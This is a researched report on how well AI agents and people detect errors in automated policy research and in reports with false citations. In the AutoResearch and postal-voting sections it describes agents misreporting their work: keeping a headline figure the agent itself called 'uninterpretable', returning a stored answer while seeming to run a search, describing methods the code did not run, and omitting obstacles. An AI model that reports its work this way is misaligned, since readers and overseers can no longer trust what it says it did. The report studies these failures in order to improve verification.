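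### Extending the postal-voting paper

In 2020 Hall and three colleagues published a study of universal postal voting, using data from counties in California, Utah and Washington between 1996 and 2018. They estimated that it raised turnout by about 2 percentage points and concluded that it favoured neither party. On 3 January 2026 Hall released an extension of the study to 2024, which Claude Code had produced in under an hour with very little supervision. Graham Straus, a doctoral student, then rebuilt the extension by hand, independently of Hall.

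Hall was therefore helping to assess his own experiment on a paper he had co-written. He also knew the subject well enough to write detailed instructions, which included eight papers for the literature review. A vaguer prompt would probably produce worse results.

Claude Code translated the original code from Stata into Python and reproduced the published estimates exactly. For the new years, it needed the date on which each Californian county adopted the Voter's Choice Act, the state law under which counties had moved to universal postal voting. It got 29 of 30 right. The error was Imperial County, which voted to adopt the Act only in July 2025. The state's website was unclear, and Claude Code counted the county as an adopter in 2024. Straus made the same mistake at first and corrected it after reading a press release.

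The new election results that the agent collected were almost identical to Straus's, with correlations above 0.999. But the agent left out California's 2021 recall election and all the 2020 and 2024 races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. Straus gathered 611 results, counting each race in each county separately, and Claude Code had only 349 of them. An auditor who checked only the rows in the agent's file would have missed these omissions.

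The table shows the estimates in percentage points. The basic specification compares counties that switched with others in the same state. The second also allows each county its own linear trend, and the third allows that trend to curve.

| Outcome and specification | Original, to 2018 | Claude Code, to 2024 | Straus, same definition | Straus, all of California from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic vote share, basic | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
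| Democratic vote share, linear trends | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Democratic vote share, quadratic trends | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Turnout, basic | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Turnout, linear trends | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Turnout, quadratic trends | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Straus and Hall treat the third row as the main result. Claude Code's estimate of 0.3 points is very close to Straus's 0.4, given a standard error of 0.3. Straus and Hall call the missing governor and senate races the agent's most important error, but leaving them out changed the estimates little because no county in Utah or Washington switched during the new period.

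The turnout estimates agree less well. With linear trends, Claude Code's estimate is a third higher than Straus's. The agent had redefined turnout as votes cast for president, so it had no turnout figure for 2022, although it had collected the data needed to calculate one.

### A definition that the law had overtaken

The last column of the table concerns a more serious problem. Until 2018, a Californian county had universal postal voting if and only if it had adopted the Voter's Choice Act. During the pandemic, the state passed a law guaranteeing every voter a mailed ballot for the 2020 general election, and it later made universal postal voting permanent. From 2020 onwards, adopting the Act no longer determined whether a county mailed everyone a ballot.

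Claude Code kept using the adoption dates, so for the new elections it compared counties that had adopted the Act with counties that had not, although both groups had universal postal voting. Straus's audit records no warning from the agent about this. Checking each date would not have revealed the problem, because even a correct adoption date no longer showed whether a county had universal postal voting.

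When Straus counted every California county as having postal voting from 2020, the main estimate rose to 0.9 points, three times Claude Code's figure. The standard error was 0.4, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 points. This estimate makes it harder to argue that postal voting has no partisan effect.

The 0.9 estimate is itself questionable, because by 2020 every county in all three states had postal voting, leaving none that had yet to switch. The regression still produces an estimate, partly by comparing counties that switched in 2020 with the five that had switched in 2018. Econometricians call this a forbidden comparison, because the comparison group has already received the treatment. A careful researcher might have decided that the study was not worth extending, because the new elections could provide little evidence about postal voting in these states.

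Claude Code also skipped an analysis that might have exposed the problem, although it was instructed to compare the effect before and after 2018. Straus ran that comparison and found that, with linear trends, adopting the Act was associated with a 2.3-point rise in turnout up to 2018 but only a 0.1-point rise afterwards. Such a drop would be expected if the other counties had started mailing ballots too. The pandemic changed much else about voting, however, so the drop does not prove this, and without trends it was smaller and not statistically significant.

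Straus and Hall understate all this in their summary. They list the adoption dates among the agent's successes and mention the change in the law only in the detailed audit.

### Analyses without a model to follow

Straus and Hall judged that Claude Code did a remarkably good job on the extension, with small mistakes of the kind a person might make. They found much more severe errors in the analyses that went beyond the original paper. In those analyses, the agent dropped the county trends, although these had changed the results in the main tables. It also put many unrelated checks into one table without explaining them. One check excluded the 2024 election, although the instructions had suggested excluding 2020.

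The agent also produced an event study, which estimates the effect separately for each year before and after a county switches. The paper says that this analysis covers only Californian counties that eventually adopted the Act, but the code explicitly includes counties that never did. A reader of the paper would be misled about which counties were compared, and could find the discrepancy only by reading the code.

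The agent kept poor records, possibly because the prompt did not ask for them clearly enough, so Straus and Hall could not fully trace how it had gathered its data either. Every work cited in its literature review exists, but the review was thin, adding only one study on postal voting to the eight papers Hall had supplied.

The contrast between the extension and the new analyses is consistent with the reproduction tests, in which agents did far better when they had the original code to show them which choices to make.

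### What one audit can establish

A reproduction benchmark treats the published number as correct, so it could not have revealed the problem with the Californian law. Straus found the problem because he had to build his own data covering years for which nobody had published an answer.

A single audit cannot give an error rate. One wrong date in 30 is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 17% even if the dates were independent draws. They are not, since the county records come largely through one state website. The audit also covers only one study. If that study relies on an outdated definition, the 95% interval for how often this happens runs from 2.5% to 100%.

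Hall picked a paper with public data, working code and a design he understood, and he used a version of Claude Code from January 2026. A policy analyst therefore can't infer from this case how often a current agent would go wrong on an unfamiliar question with untidy data.

Auditors can also make the same errors as the agent. If Straus had not read the press release about Imperial County, he would have agreed with Claude Code and reported that all 30 dates were correct. His comparison table also mistakenly gives two significance stars to a turnout estimate of 1.7 points with a standard error of 0.5, which qualifies for three under the thresholds in the table's note.

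More audits would narrow the uncertainty, but they are slow. Straus's audit is dated five days after Hall released the paper, which an agent had produced in less than an hour. The econometrician Scott Cunningham, who writes as causalinf, has described a similar imbalance. According to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a set of summaries of his posts, he had Claude Code choose a topic, collect data and write a paper on cannabis legalisation in about three and a half hours. He credited his twenty years of experience for catching an error in how the code combined its estimates.

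### Hundreds of automated policy papers

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab, offers far more studies to examine. It had produced 912 economics papers by the time of *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026). Professor David Yanagizawa-Drott launched the project, according to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). A catalogue entry titled *Project APE* quotes the motive: "Most policies — probably millions of them globally — are never rigorously evaluated."

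*Project APE: Can Policy Evaluation Be Automated?*, a summary of the lab's methodology, describes a system in which Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, proposes a question, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis in R, and drafts the paper. If it cannot get the data, it is supposed to change the question and never invent numbers. Eleven models from seven companies rank ideas, check code and review drafts. Separate reviews cover the theory, the tables and figures, and the prose. Simulated referees then write reports that the agent uses to revise the paper. The project also scans the code for fabricated data and tests whether the results replicate.

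The project enters the finished papers in a tournament against 43 articles from two leading economics journals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares two papers at a time. The project hides which one an AI wrote and swaps their order to guard against a preference for whichever comes first. *The Ideation Bottleneck* lists five criteria: the strategy for identifying cause and effect, novelty, policy relevance, quality of execution, and scope. After each match, a rating system updates its estimate of both papers' quality.

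The AI papers had won between 4.7% and 7.6% of their matches by early March 2026, according to Personal Learnings. Most human papers would also lose to articles in top journals, and a win rate does not measure reliability. Claude Code's postal-voting paper used a standard design and correctly copied dates, so a judge comparing it with another paper would have had little reason to check whether Californian law had changed. Using a judge from a different company reduces the risk that it favours its own style of writing, but does not give it background information such as changes in the law.

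The project's integrity checks have a similar limit. They can catch invented data and code that doesn't produce the reported results, but they can't catch a wrong definition. *HLER* (2026), which proposes a system with more human involvement, says that APE's full automation also reveals problems with invented hypotheses and limited checks on whether a study is feasible.

### A sign of p-hacking that came from rounding

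Cunningham collected 651 of these papers and used GPT-4o to classify their methods. Most used difference-in-differences. He wrote in the post listed by Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* that his main aim was to learn how agents believe humans present such findings. He also looked for p-hacking and reported signs of it on 27 March 2026.

Cunningham's test used the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. Results with a t-statistic above about 1.96 are significant at the 5% level. If researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it crosses that threshold, too many results will fall just above it and too few just below. He found a spike at 2 and a bunching ratio of 1.52, where a ratio near 1 would mean no excess.

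Three days later, Cunningham retracted the claim after a reader's question led him to the cause. He had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers printed in the papers. For example, an estimate of 0.016 with a standard error of 0.012 has a true t-statistic of 1.33, but a table with two decimal places shows 0.02 and 0.01, which gives exactly 2. An estimate of 0.024 with a standard error of 0.008 has a true t-statistic of 3, but it also becomes 2 after rounding. Any true t-statistic between 1 and 5 can produce these printed figures and so appear just above the significance threshold. When he dropped the values of exactly 2, the ratio fell to 1.02, as Personal Learnings reports.

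So the 651 papers no longer provide evidence of p-hacking, but they do not rule it out. A bunching test detects searches that stop as soon as a result becomes significant. But an agent that runs 30 regressions and always reports the most significant one creates no jump at 1.96, because it picks the largest t-statistic whether that is 1.7 or 3.4. Agents behaved more like this when Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding.

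A later experiment by Cunningham shows that such a search may reveal little in a finished paper. In *Claude Code 45* (Cunningham, 2026), he gave 300 agents data on the minimum wage and asked them to estimate its effect on employment. Some agents read only a guide to the method, while others also read a short summary of either four papers that had found job losses or four that had found no effect.

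In the first wave, all 150 agents had to use one recent estimator, and the distribution of estimates was similar whatever they had read. In the second wave, agents could also choose an older regression method that permits forbidden comparisons. Those who had read about job losses chose it about 24 percentage points more often than the others and found larger losses on average. Cunningham attributes the shift mainly to longer study periods and a different way of measuring the wage increases, rather than to the older method's known bias. Each choice has many precedents in published work, so a referee who saw one of these papers would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had searched for a result. In the session logs, however, he found agents abandoning specifications that contradicted what they had read.

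### Methods that the code never ran

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. Each task stated what was known and what remained unresolved, but left out the papers' findings. Eight combinations of agent and model each attempted every task without human help, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because reading the logs and code of hundreds of studies is too much work for people, an AI auditor compared each report with the code, data and logs behind it, using a list of 45 kinds of failure.

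| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identified a critical flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| The report overstated the results or concealed negative ones | 78.1% |
| The method did not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code differed from the method described | 72.1% |
| The report made claims that could not be traced to the code or a run | 60.5% |

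In one run, an agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had learned so little that it did little better than predicting the average every time. The agent noticed this and wrote in its own review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a simple comparison with one line of code, but it did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

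In another task, the agent had to search for the best setting in a quantum computing problem. It submitted a program that contained a real search but skipped it by default and returned a stored answer. The agent disclosed this in the code comments, but anyone who read only the results, or checked only that the program contained a search, would have concluded that the agent had done the search. The equivalent in a policy study would be a replication script that prints a saved coefficient unless the user changes an option.

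How often agents made up results depended heavily on the model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found made-up results in 3 of 100 runs for both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-max. Unsupported claims, including descriptions of methods that the code did not carry out, appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. Better models may therefore rarely fabricate numbers but still write text that does not match their code, a problem Straus also found in Claude Code's event study.

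The percentages in the table need caution if they are read as error rates, which a single audit cannot provide. The auditor recorded an average of almost 16 failures per run and did not weight them by importance, so a run can count as "overstated" because of a sentence that would mislead few readers. On the 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 15% of the failures the auditor reported were ones the experts did not find, and it missed about 19% of the failures they did find. The top row of the table belongs to a group of failures that the researchers treat as less certain, because labelling them requires judging what the agent understood. Seventy of the tasks also had no measurable target, so a flawed process did not always mean a false conclusion.

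The cases described in detail come from mathematics, physics and engineering. Social scientists can conclude from them that such failures occur across current systems, but not that 72% of agent-written policy papers misdescribe their code.

### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent can also mislead by leaving out the obstacles that prevented it from doing the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports that agents omitted critical limitations in 62.2% of the 800 runs, though those limitations include more than such obstacles.

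When an agent does not report an obstacle, readers may be unable to tell its effects from a deliberate choice. Claude Code's extension contained no 2020 or 2024 races for governor or senator in Utah and Washington, and Straus could not tell whether the agent had thought them unnecessary or had failed to get them. Straus himself found Utah's official results so awkward to use that he took the figures from news outlets instead. A reader of the agent's paper would see only a table with 2,376 observations, and would not suspect that anything was missing without knowing that the full set contained about 230 more.

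## False references in published government and consultancy reports

Anyone can look up a reference, so outsiders can catch a fabricated citation without seeing the data or code behind a report. Since 2025, academics, journalists and a lawyer have found false references in government documents from four countries and in reports by large consultancies. No public evidence links any of these cases to an AI agent or a deep research tool. In the one case where the firm named its models, it had used older ones as writing aids. A false reference written by an agent would still have to get past the same kind of review.

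### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare compliance system

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review whether the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations, followed the law and the department's own policy. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and dated its final report 4 July 2025.

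Three days earlier, a DEWR official had sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems. The list, published in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), covers broken links in 11 footnotes and three problems with page numbers. It does not mention a nonexistent book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which the final report cites in six footnotes, each with page numbers. The reference was probably already in the draft that the official checked, since Deloitte had also cited the book in a companion statement dated 18 June, but it had no link to test.

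On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* passed on a welfare academic's concerns. Crawford had confirmed that she did not write two books that the report attributed to her. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist, and one by Terry Carney had the wrong title. Deloitte assured DEWR the same day that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation in the report's summary of a court case. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order by "Justice Davis", but the judge's name was Davies and the order has no such paragraphs.

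Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September. At the end of the project, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, to shorten the case summary and to complete and format the citations. The team had given the tools a full source list. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

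Some of the replacements Deloitte offered on 22 August look like sources that someone found afterwards, though the documents do not show how Deloitte chose them. It offered Adams's article on the structure of the Information Commissioner's office in place of her supposed article on choice and social security. It replaced the invented Crawford book with the same co-written chapter in all six footnotes, without page numbers. These replacements fit poorly with the explanation that the tools had only garbled real sources, because Deloitte could then have restored the originals from its list.

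DEWR staff then checked the footnotes one by one and found more sources they could not locate. They queried the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in two footnotes but passed the same error in two others. They also passed a web address that ended with the department's domain name repeated several times, each followed by "+2", which looks like text copied from ChatGPT's source labels. Their notes mostly concern whether a source exists and has the right details, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

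The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse software code. It complained in a letter of 8 September that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the citation errors (DEWR, *Documents released under FOI*, 2025). It demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte did so. Deloitte's list of changes to the report includes a disclosure that AI was used on code, as agreed, but no disclosure that it was used on citations.

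The corrected version of Deloitte's report removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Deloitte kept all its findings and recommendations. DEWR published a further corrected version in February 2026 (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2026), so the first correction apparently missed some errors.

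### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a US commission chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on the causes of chronic disease in children, with 522 footnotes. Reporters at the news site NOTUS spent five days checking them, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*. NOTUS's *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) reported that seven of the sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was surprised to learn that the commission's report listed her as first author of a study on adolescent anxiety.

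Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease, denied writing a paper that the report cited on overprescribing. He had done similar research, but he told NOTUS that it could not support the report's claim. His research covered one public insurance programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015, while the report was describing the whole country in 2025, so citing his real paper instead would still have left the claim unsupported.

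The government issued a new version of the MAHA report on 29 May. Its official statement, quoted in NTD's *MAHA Report Updated After Nonexistent Citations Found* (2025), described the problems as "minor citation and formatting errors" and maintained that the substance was the same. But *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) found that the new version also reworded some of the findings that had rested on the false citations. Experts told Tuquero that the errors were typical of AI, which suggests but does not prove that AI produced them.

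A quick check would probably have missed the false references. Seven of the 522 references (1.3%) were false, so a reviewer who looked up ten at random would have had about an 87% chance of finding none of them. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have had to look up nearly 150.

### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

In August 2025, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published its Education Accord, a ten-year plan with 110 recommendations for schools and universities. Two professors led the work for 18 months, at a cost of C$755,000. In September, journalists at CBC and Radio-Canada reported that the plan contained at least 15 citations of works that do not exist. One was a 2008 film called *Schoolyard Games* (Price, 2025, in *Canada*). According to DigiconAsia (2025), some of the false references came from style guides that describe their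 examples as fictitious. A web search for such a reference can return an exact match, so a reviewer has to open the page to see that it is only an example.

The professors said of the false citations in the Education Accord that they could "only assume that it happened with government". The education minister at the time maintained that the citations had not affected the text or the recommendations. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that, after a change of government, the education department acknowledged that AI had generated the citations. The department took the report offline and hired an outside editing firm to check every reference. It has not publicly established who used the AI or at what stage. Saved drafts from before and after the professors handed over their text could settle this.

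In November 2025 The Independent, a local news outlet, found four false citations in a C$1.6 million health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for the same province. Martha MacLeod, a nursing professor named as co-author of one cited article, confirmed to Medicine Hat News (2025) that it does not exist. According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations, but not to write the plan. It promised corrections and stood by the plan's findings. The discovery came less than two months after the Australian refund, but a different national branch of Deloitte wrote the plan, possibly before the Australian errors became public.

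### Cases from 2026

South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later. At least 10% of its academic references were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The news outlet News24 discovered them (ITWeb, 2026) after Cabinet had already approved the draft (African News Agency, 2026). The minister responsible called AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation" (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). If 10% of the academic references were false, looking up ten at random would have exposed at least one false reference about 65% of the time.

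In the United States, false references appeared in rules for awarding public money. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required programmes that prevent teenage pregnancy to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the body works in good health. By law, three-quarters of the money must go to programmes that repeat approaches proven effective. Yet HHS acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy.

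Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports what Kate Talmor, a lawyer for organisations suing HHS, found when she looked up the seven articles cited in the notices. Two appeared to be invented, and three were attributed to real authors but to journals that had never published the work. Those authors had written similar articles elsewhere, but these did not support the claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

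Talmor had an interest in finding errors, but the judge, Christopher Cooper, relied on her findings and called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". In August, his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) blocked the policy until a final ruling. His reasons included the references, vague requirements and a lack of evidence for teaching only abstinence.

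Consultancies have had similar problems in reports they publish to attract clients. KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, examined the report's 45 citations (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). The Irish Times' *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes hallucinations in Middle East marketing reports from PwC, the firm that produced the strict citation audit *Cited but Not Verified*. In November, Accenture was accused of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

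### Who found the errors, and what reviewers had checked

| Document | Who found the false references | Evidence of AI use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | An academic, then a journalist | Deloitte admitted it | Partial refund, recommendations unchanged |
| US child health report | Journalists | Experts inferred it | New version, some findings reworded |
| Newfoundland education plan | Journalists and educators | Government acknowledged it | Offline for correction |
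| Newfoundland health plan | Journalists | Deloitte admitted it | Citations corrected, findings unchanged |
| South African AI policy | Journalists | Minister thought it likely | Withdrawn |
| US teenage pregnancy notices | An opposing lawyer | Judge inferred it | Blocked until a final ruling |

Outsiders found the false references in all six documents, but this does not show that internal review usually fails, because the public never hears about false references that reviewers remove before publication. Deloitte's review in Australia did catch some errors.

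The Australian documents are more informative because they show what people checked. The DEWR official tested links, which could not expose an invented book that had no link. Deloitte treated the AI work as formatting and did it at the end, so anyone who had reviewed the analysis earlier would not have seen the errors it introduced. The firm wrote in September that staff had reviewed the output, but in October its chief executive conceded, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

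Deloitte and the governments often insisted that the false references had not affected the conclusions. This can be true. Much of the Australian review, for example, relied on software code, interviews and internal documents, so its recommendations may be sound without the academic sources. But if a firm can delete a source without changing the recommendation, the recommendation did not depend on that source, and the original footnote misled readers about the evidence. The HHS notices are different because the law required proof that the approach worked, and the notices cited false references as that proof.

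Those responsible have faced uneven consequences. In Australia, the partner in charge was leaving Deloitte by December 2025, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a newspaper story reposted on the blog amediadragon. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the government was also reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. Newfoundland added safeguards to its contract templates in January 2026, according to Canadian Accountant (2026). But the province's accounting regulator concluded that it had no power to investigate the Deloitte company that wrote the health plan, according to Brake's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (2026).

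### Why the cases give no error rate

Nobody knows how many policy reports used AI and had no false references. Six faulty reports would be alarming if governments had produced 60 with AI's help, but much less so if they had produced 60,000. The number of faulty reports is also unknown, because reporters don't check most reports thoroughly. To estimate how often reports contain false references, someone would have to check every reference in a random sample of them.

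Public incidents also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove. Crawford, Farber and MacLeod could each show that a reference was false by saying that they had not written the work. But if a policy report drops a county from its data or uses an outdated legal definition, as Claude Code did in the postal-voting study, a journalist would have to redo part of the analysis to find the error.

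## Which checks catch which errors

Different errors need different checks. Looking up a reference can expose an invented source, but not a specification that an agent tried but did not report. Researchers have measured how well some checks work, while others have only been recommended.

### Human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether AI helps people check published social science. At seven events between February and November 2024, the organisers assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few selected results from one study in a leading economics, political science or psychology journal, look for errors in its code and data, and propose and run up to two robustness checks. The organisers had already found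 coding errors in the studies but did not tell the teams about them.

Teams were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, and the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were trusted not to read the article, data or code. ChatGPT ran GPT-4 at first and GPT-4o later.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
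|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

A major error was one that could affect the claim under test, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. A good robustness check had to be clear, feasible, new and relevant to the credibility of the study's method.

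AI-led teams did worst on every measure. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and found fewer than half as many major errors. After adjustment for team size, software and skill, the gap was about one major error per team (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). The experiment doesn't show why. The assisted teams that used ChatGPT most found slightly more errors than those that used it less, which doesn't fit the explanation that ChatGPT simply distracted people from reading the code.

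None of the groups was good at finding errors. The average team missed 85% of the known ones. The regression estimates imply that human-only teams, with three trained people and most of a day, missed roughly 78%, and AI-led teams missed 93%.

Later agents have done better at reproduction. Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks set by Alizadeh and colleagues, and agents tested by Kohler and colleagues rebuilt much of the analysis without the original code. The AI-led teams also used ChatGPT, which could run only Python, while the studies used Stata or R. People often had to run its code themselves and give it the error messages, which coding agents don't require.

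But the later tests measure whether an agent can reproduce the published number, not whether it notices when that number is wrong. Nobody appears to have repeated the search for coding errors with current agents. The finding that AI-led teams do worst is therefore out of date for reproducing results, and it is unclear whether it still holds for detecting errors.

### Checking the citations

Testing whether a cited web address exists is the easiest check to automate. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that requests each address and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. It labels the address as live, dead but once real, probably invented, or unknown. They let three models use it to correct their citations before finishing their answers to 435 expert-written questions. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini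 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The true remaining rates of dead addresses are probably somewhat higher, because paywalls and blocks on automated visitors left 10% to 20% of addresses unclassified. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unclassified addresses in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked, which leaves up to 11% dead. For Claude, with about 20% unclassified, that could add 2 percentage points to the 0.8%. The published figures also conflict slightly. Probably invented addresses are listed as 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final citations, and since every invented address should also count as dead, the dead rate should be at least that high.

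GPT-5.1 cited about 11 addresses per question in this test, compared with 46 in the main audit, where it did not have the program. A model can lower its error rate by dropping citations as well as by finding better ones, and the test did not measure whether the remaining pages supported the text. A weak model may not benefit much. GPT-5-nano called the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

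To catch an unsupported citation, someone has to open the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. For example, *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026), a paper on auditing agents, states that 86% of reports passed AI review in the study by Bertran and colleagues. That study's figure is 67%, and the 86% comes from Miao and colleagues. The cited paper exists and is on the topic, so only a reader who looked for the number in it would notice the error.

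The nearest test of looking up cited sources comes from astrophysics and machine learning. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares how well 12 AI reviewers found 357 errors that researchers planted in 30 recent preprints, half from each field. One system, SKEPTHICAL, had to retrieve the cited sources before judging a citation. It found far more of the citation errors in astrophysics than any other system, but did no better than the best single model in machine learning, apparently because the models had already learned that literature. Looking up the source probably helps most on topics that a model has learned little about, which would include many narrow policy questions.

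A model can also correct some of its own errors by checking the papers it cited in a separate pass. In Zyskind's test, models rejected most of their own overstated claims when they did this. But these checks start from the reference list, so they can't reveal a relevant study that the agent never cited.

### Rerunning the code and reading the logs

Rerunning the code on a clean computer shows whether the code produces the reported numbers. This should expose an invented coefficient, a stored answer, or a table left over from an earlier version of the script. The rerun has to start from the raw files, because a cleaned dataset already contains any mistakes the agent made in merging or recoding. The check is sensible, but no study has measured how many agent errors it catches.

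Rerunning a study's code can miss errors because it repeats them. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, nearly all the human-only teams reproduced the published numbers using code that contained known errors. If a script drops St. Louis County, every rerun will drop it too, and the estimate will match the published one exactly.

A reviewer who reads the code can check whether it matches the written description. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) presents the views of 45 scientists on human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* journals. One scientist singled out an AI reviewer that had read a paper's Python scripts. The AI reviewer reported that the code ran a validation test on only 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region, although the paper under review described 1,000 random iterations. It also reported that the code used seven predictors, while the paper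 mentioned nine. Straus found the same kind of mismatch in Claude Code's event study. These examples don't establish how often reviewers catch such errors.

Logs record attempts that the paper leaves out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that do machine-learning research without human help. They looked for faults such as choosing which experiment to report by its score on the test data, which is a form of p-hacking. A language model that audited only the finished paper was right about whether such faults were present 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

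An auditor that is wrong in a quarter of cases can help a person decide where to look, but it can't certify a study. The systems and the auditor date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Even a better auditor will need the logs, because a finished paper doesn't show which experiments its author discarded. The user has to ask for the logs before the work begins, and Hall did not clearly do so in the prompt for the postal-voting study.

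### Rebuilding part of the data by hand

Straus found the missing election results and the outdated legal definition by rebuilding the postal-voting data himself. This is the best evidence for rebuilding data as a check, but it is a single case and the work was slow.

Rebuilding a random sample is cheaper, but it matters where the sample comes from. Claude Code had 349 of the 611 election results that Straus collected. If a person had drawn ten from a complete official list and looked for each in the agent's file, the chance of finding all ten would have been about

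(349 / 611)^10 ≈ 0.004.

The person would almost certainly have found that results were missing. Checking ten rows from the agent's own file would have revealed none of the omissions.

Small samples often miss rare errors. One of the 30 dates on which counties adopted the new voting system was wrong, and checking ten at random would have found it only a third of the time. The person checking also has to ask whether the meaning of "adopting the system" had changed since 2018. They should record each value before seeing the agent's, because it is easy to accept a plausible value that is already filled in.

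### How many errors AI reviewers find

A second model can check a finished report for errors, but it will probably miss some. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but all the systems combined found 93.

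No system found the remaining seven, all of which were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and the statement that it reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader cannot rule out p-hacking. A human reviewer with a checklist of required statements might have noticed they were missing, though Litvak didn't test this.

Pooling also increases the number of comments someone has to read. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors in the ten papers and made 512 comments, while the 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641 comments in total, including duplicates. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were correct. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean papers, but those papers came from other fields.

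Adding a reviewer from another company seems to catch more errors, though it is unclear why. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The records of the Claude reviews were also incomplete.

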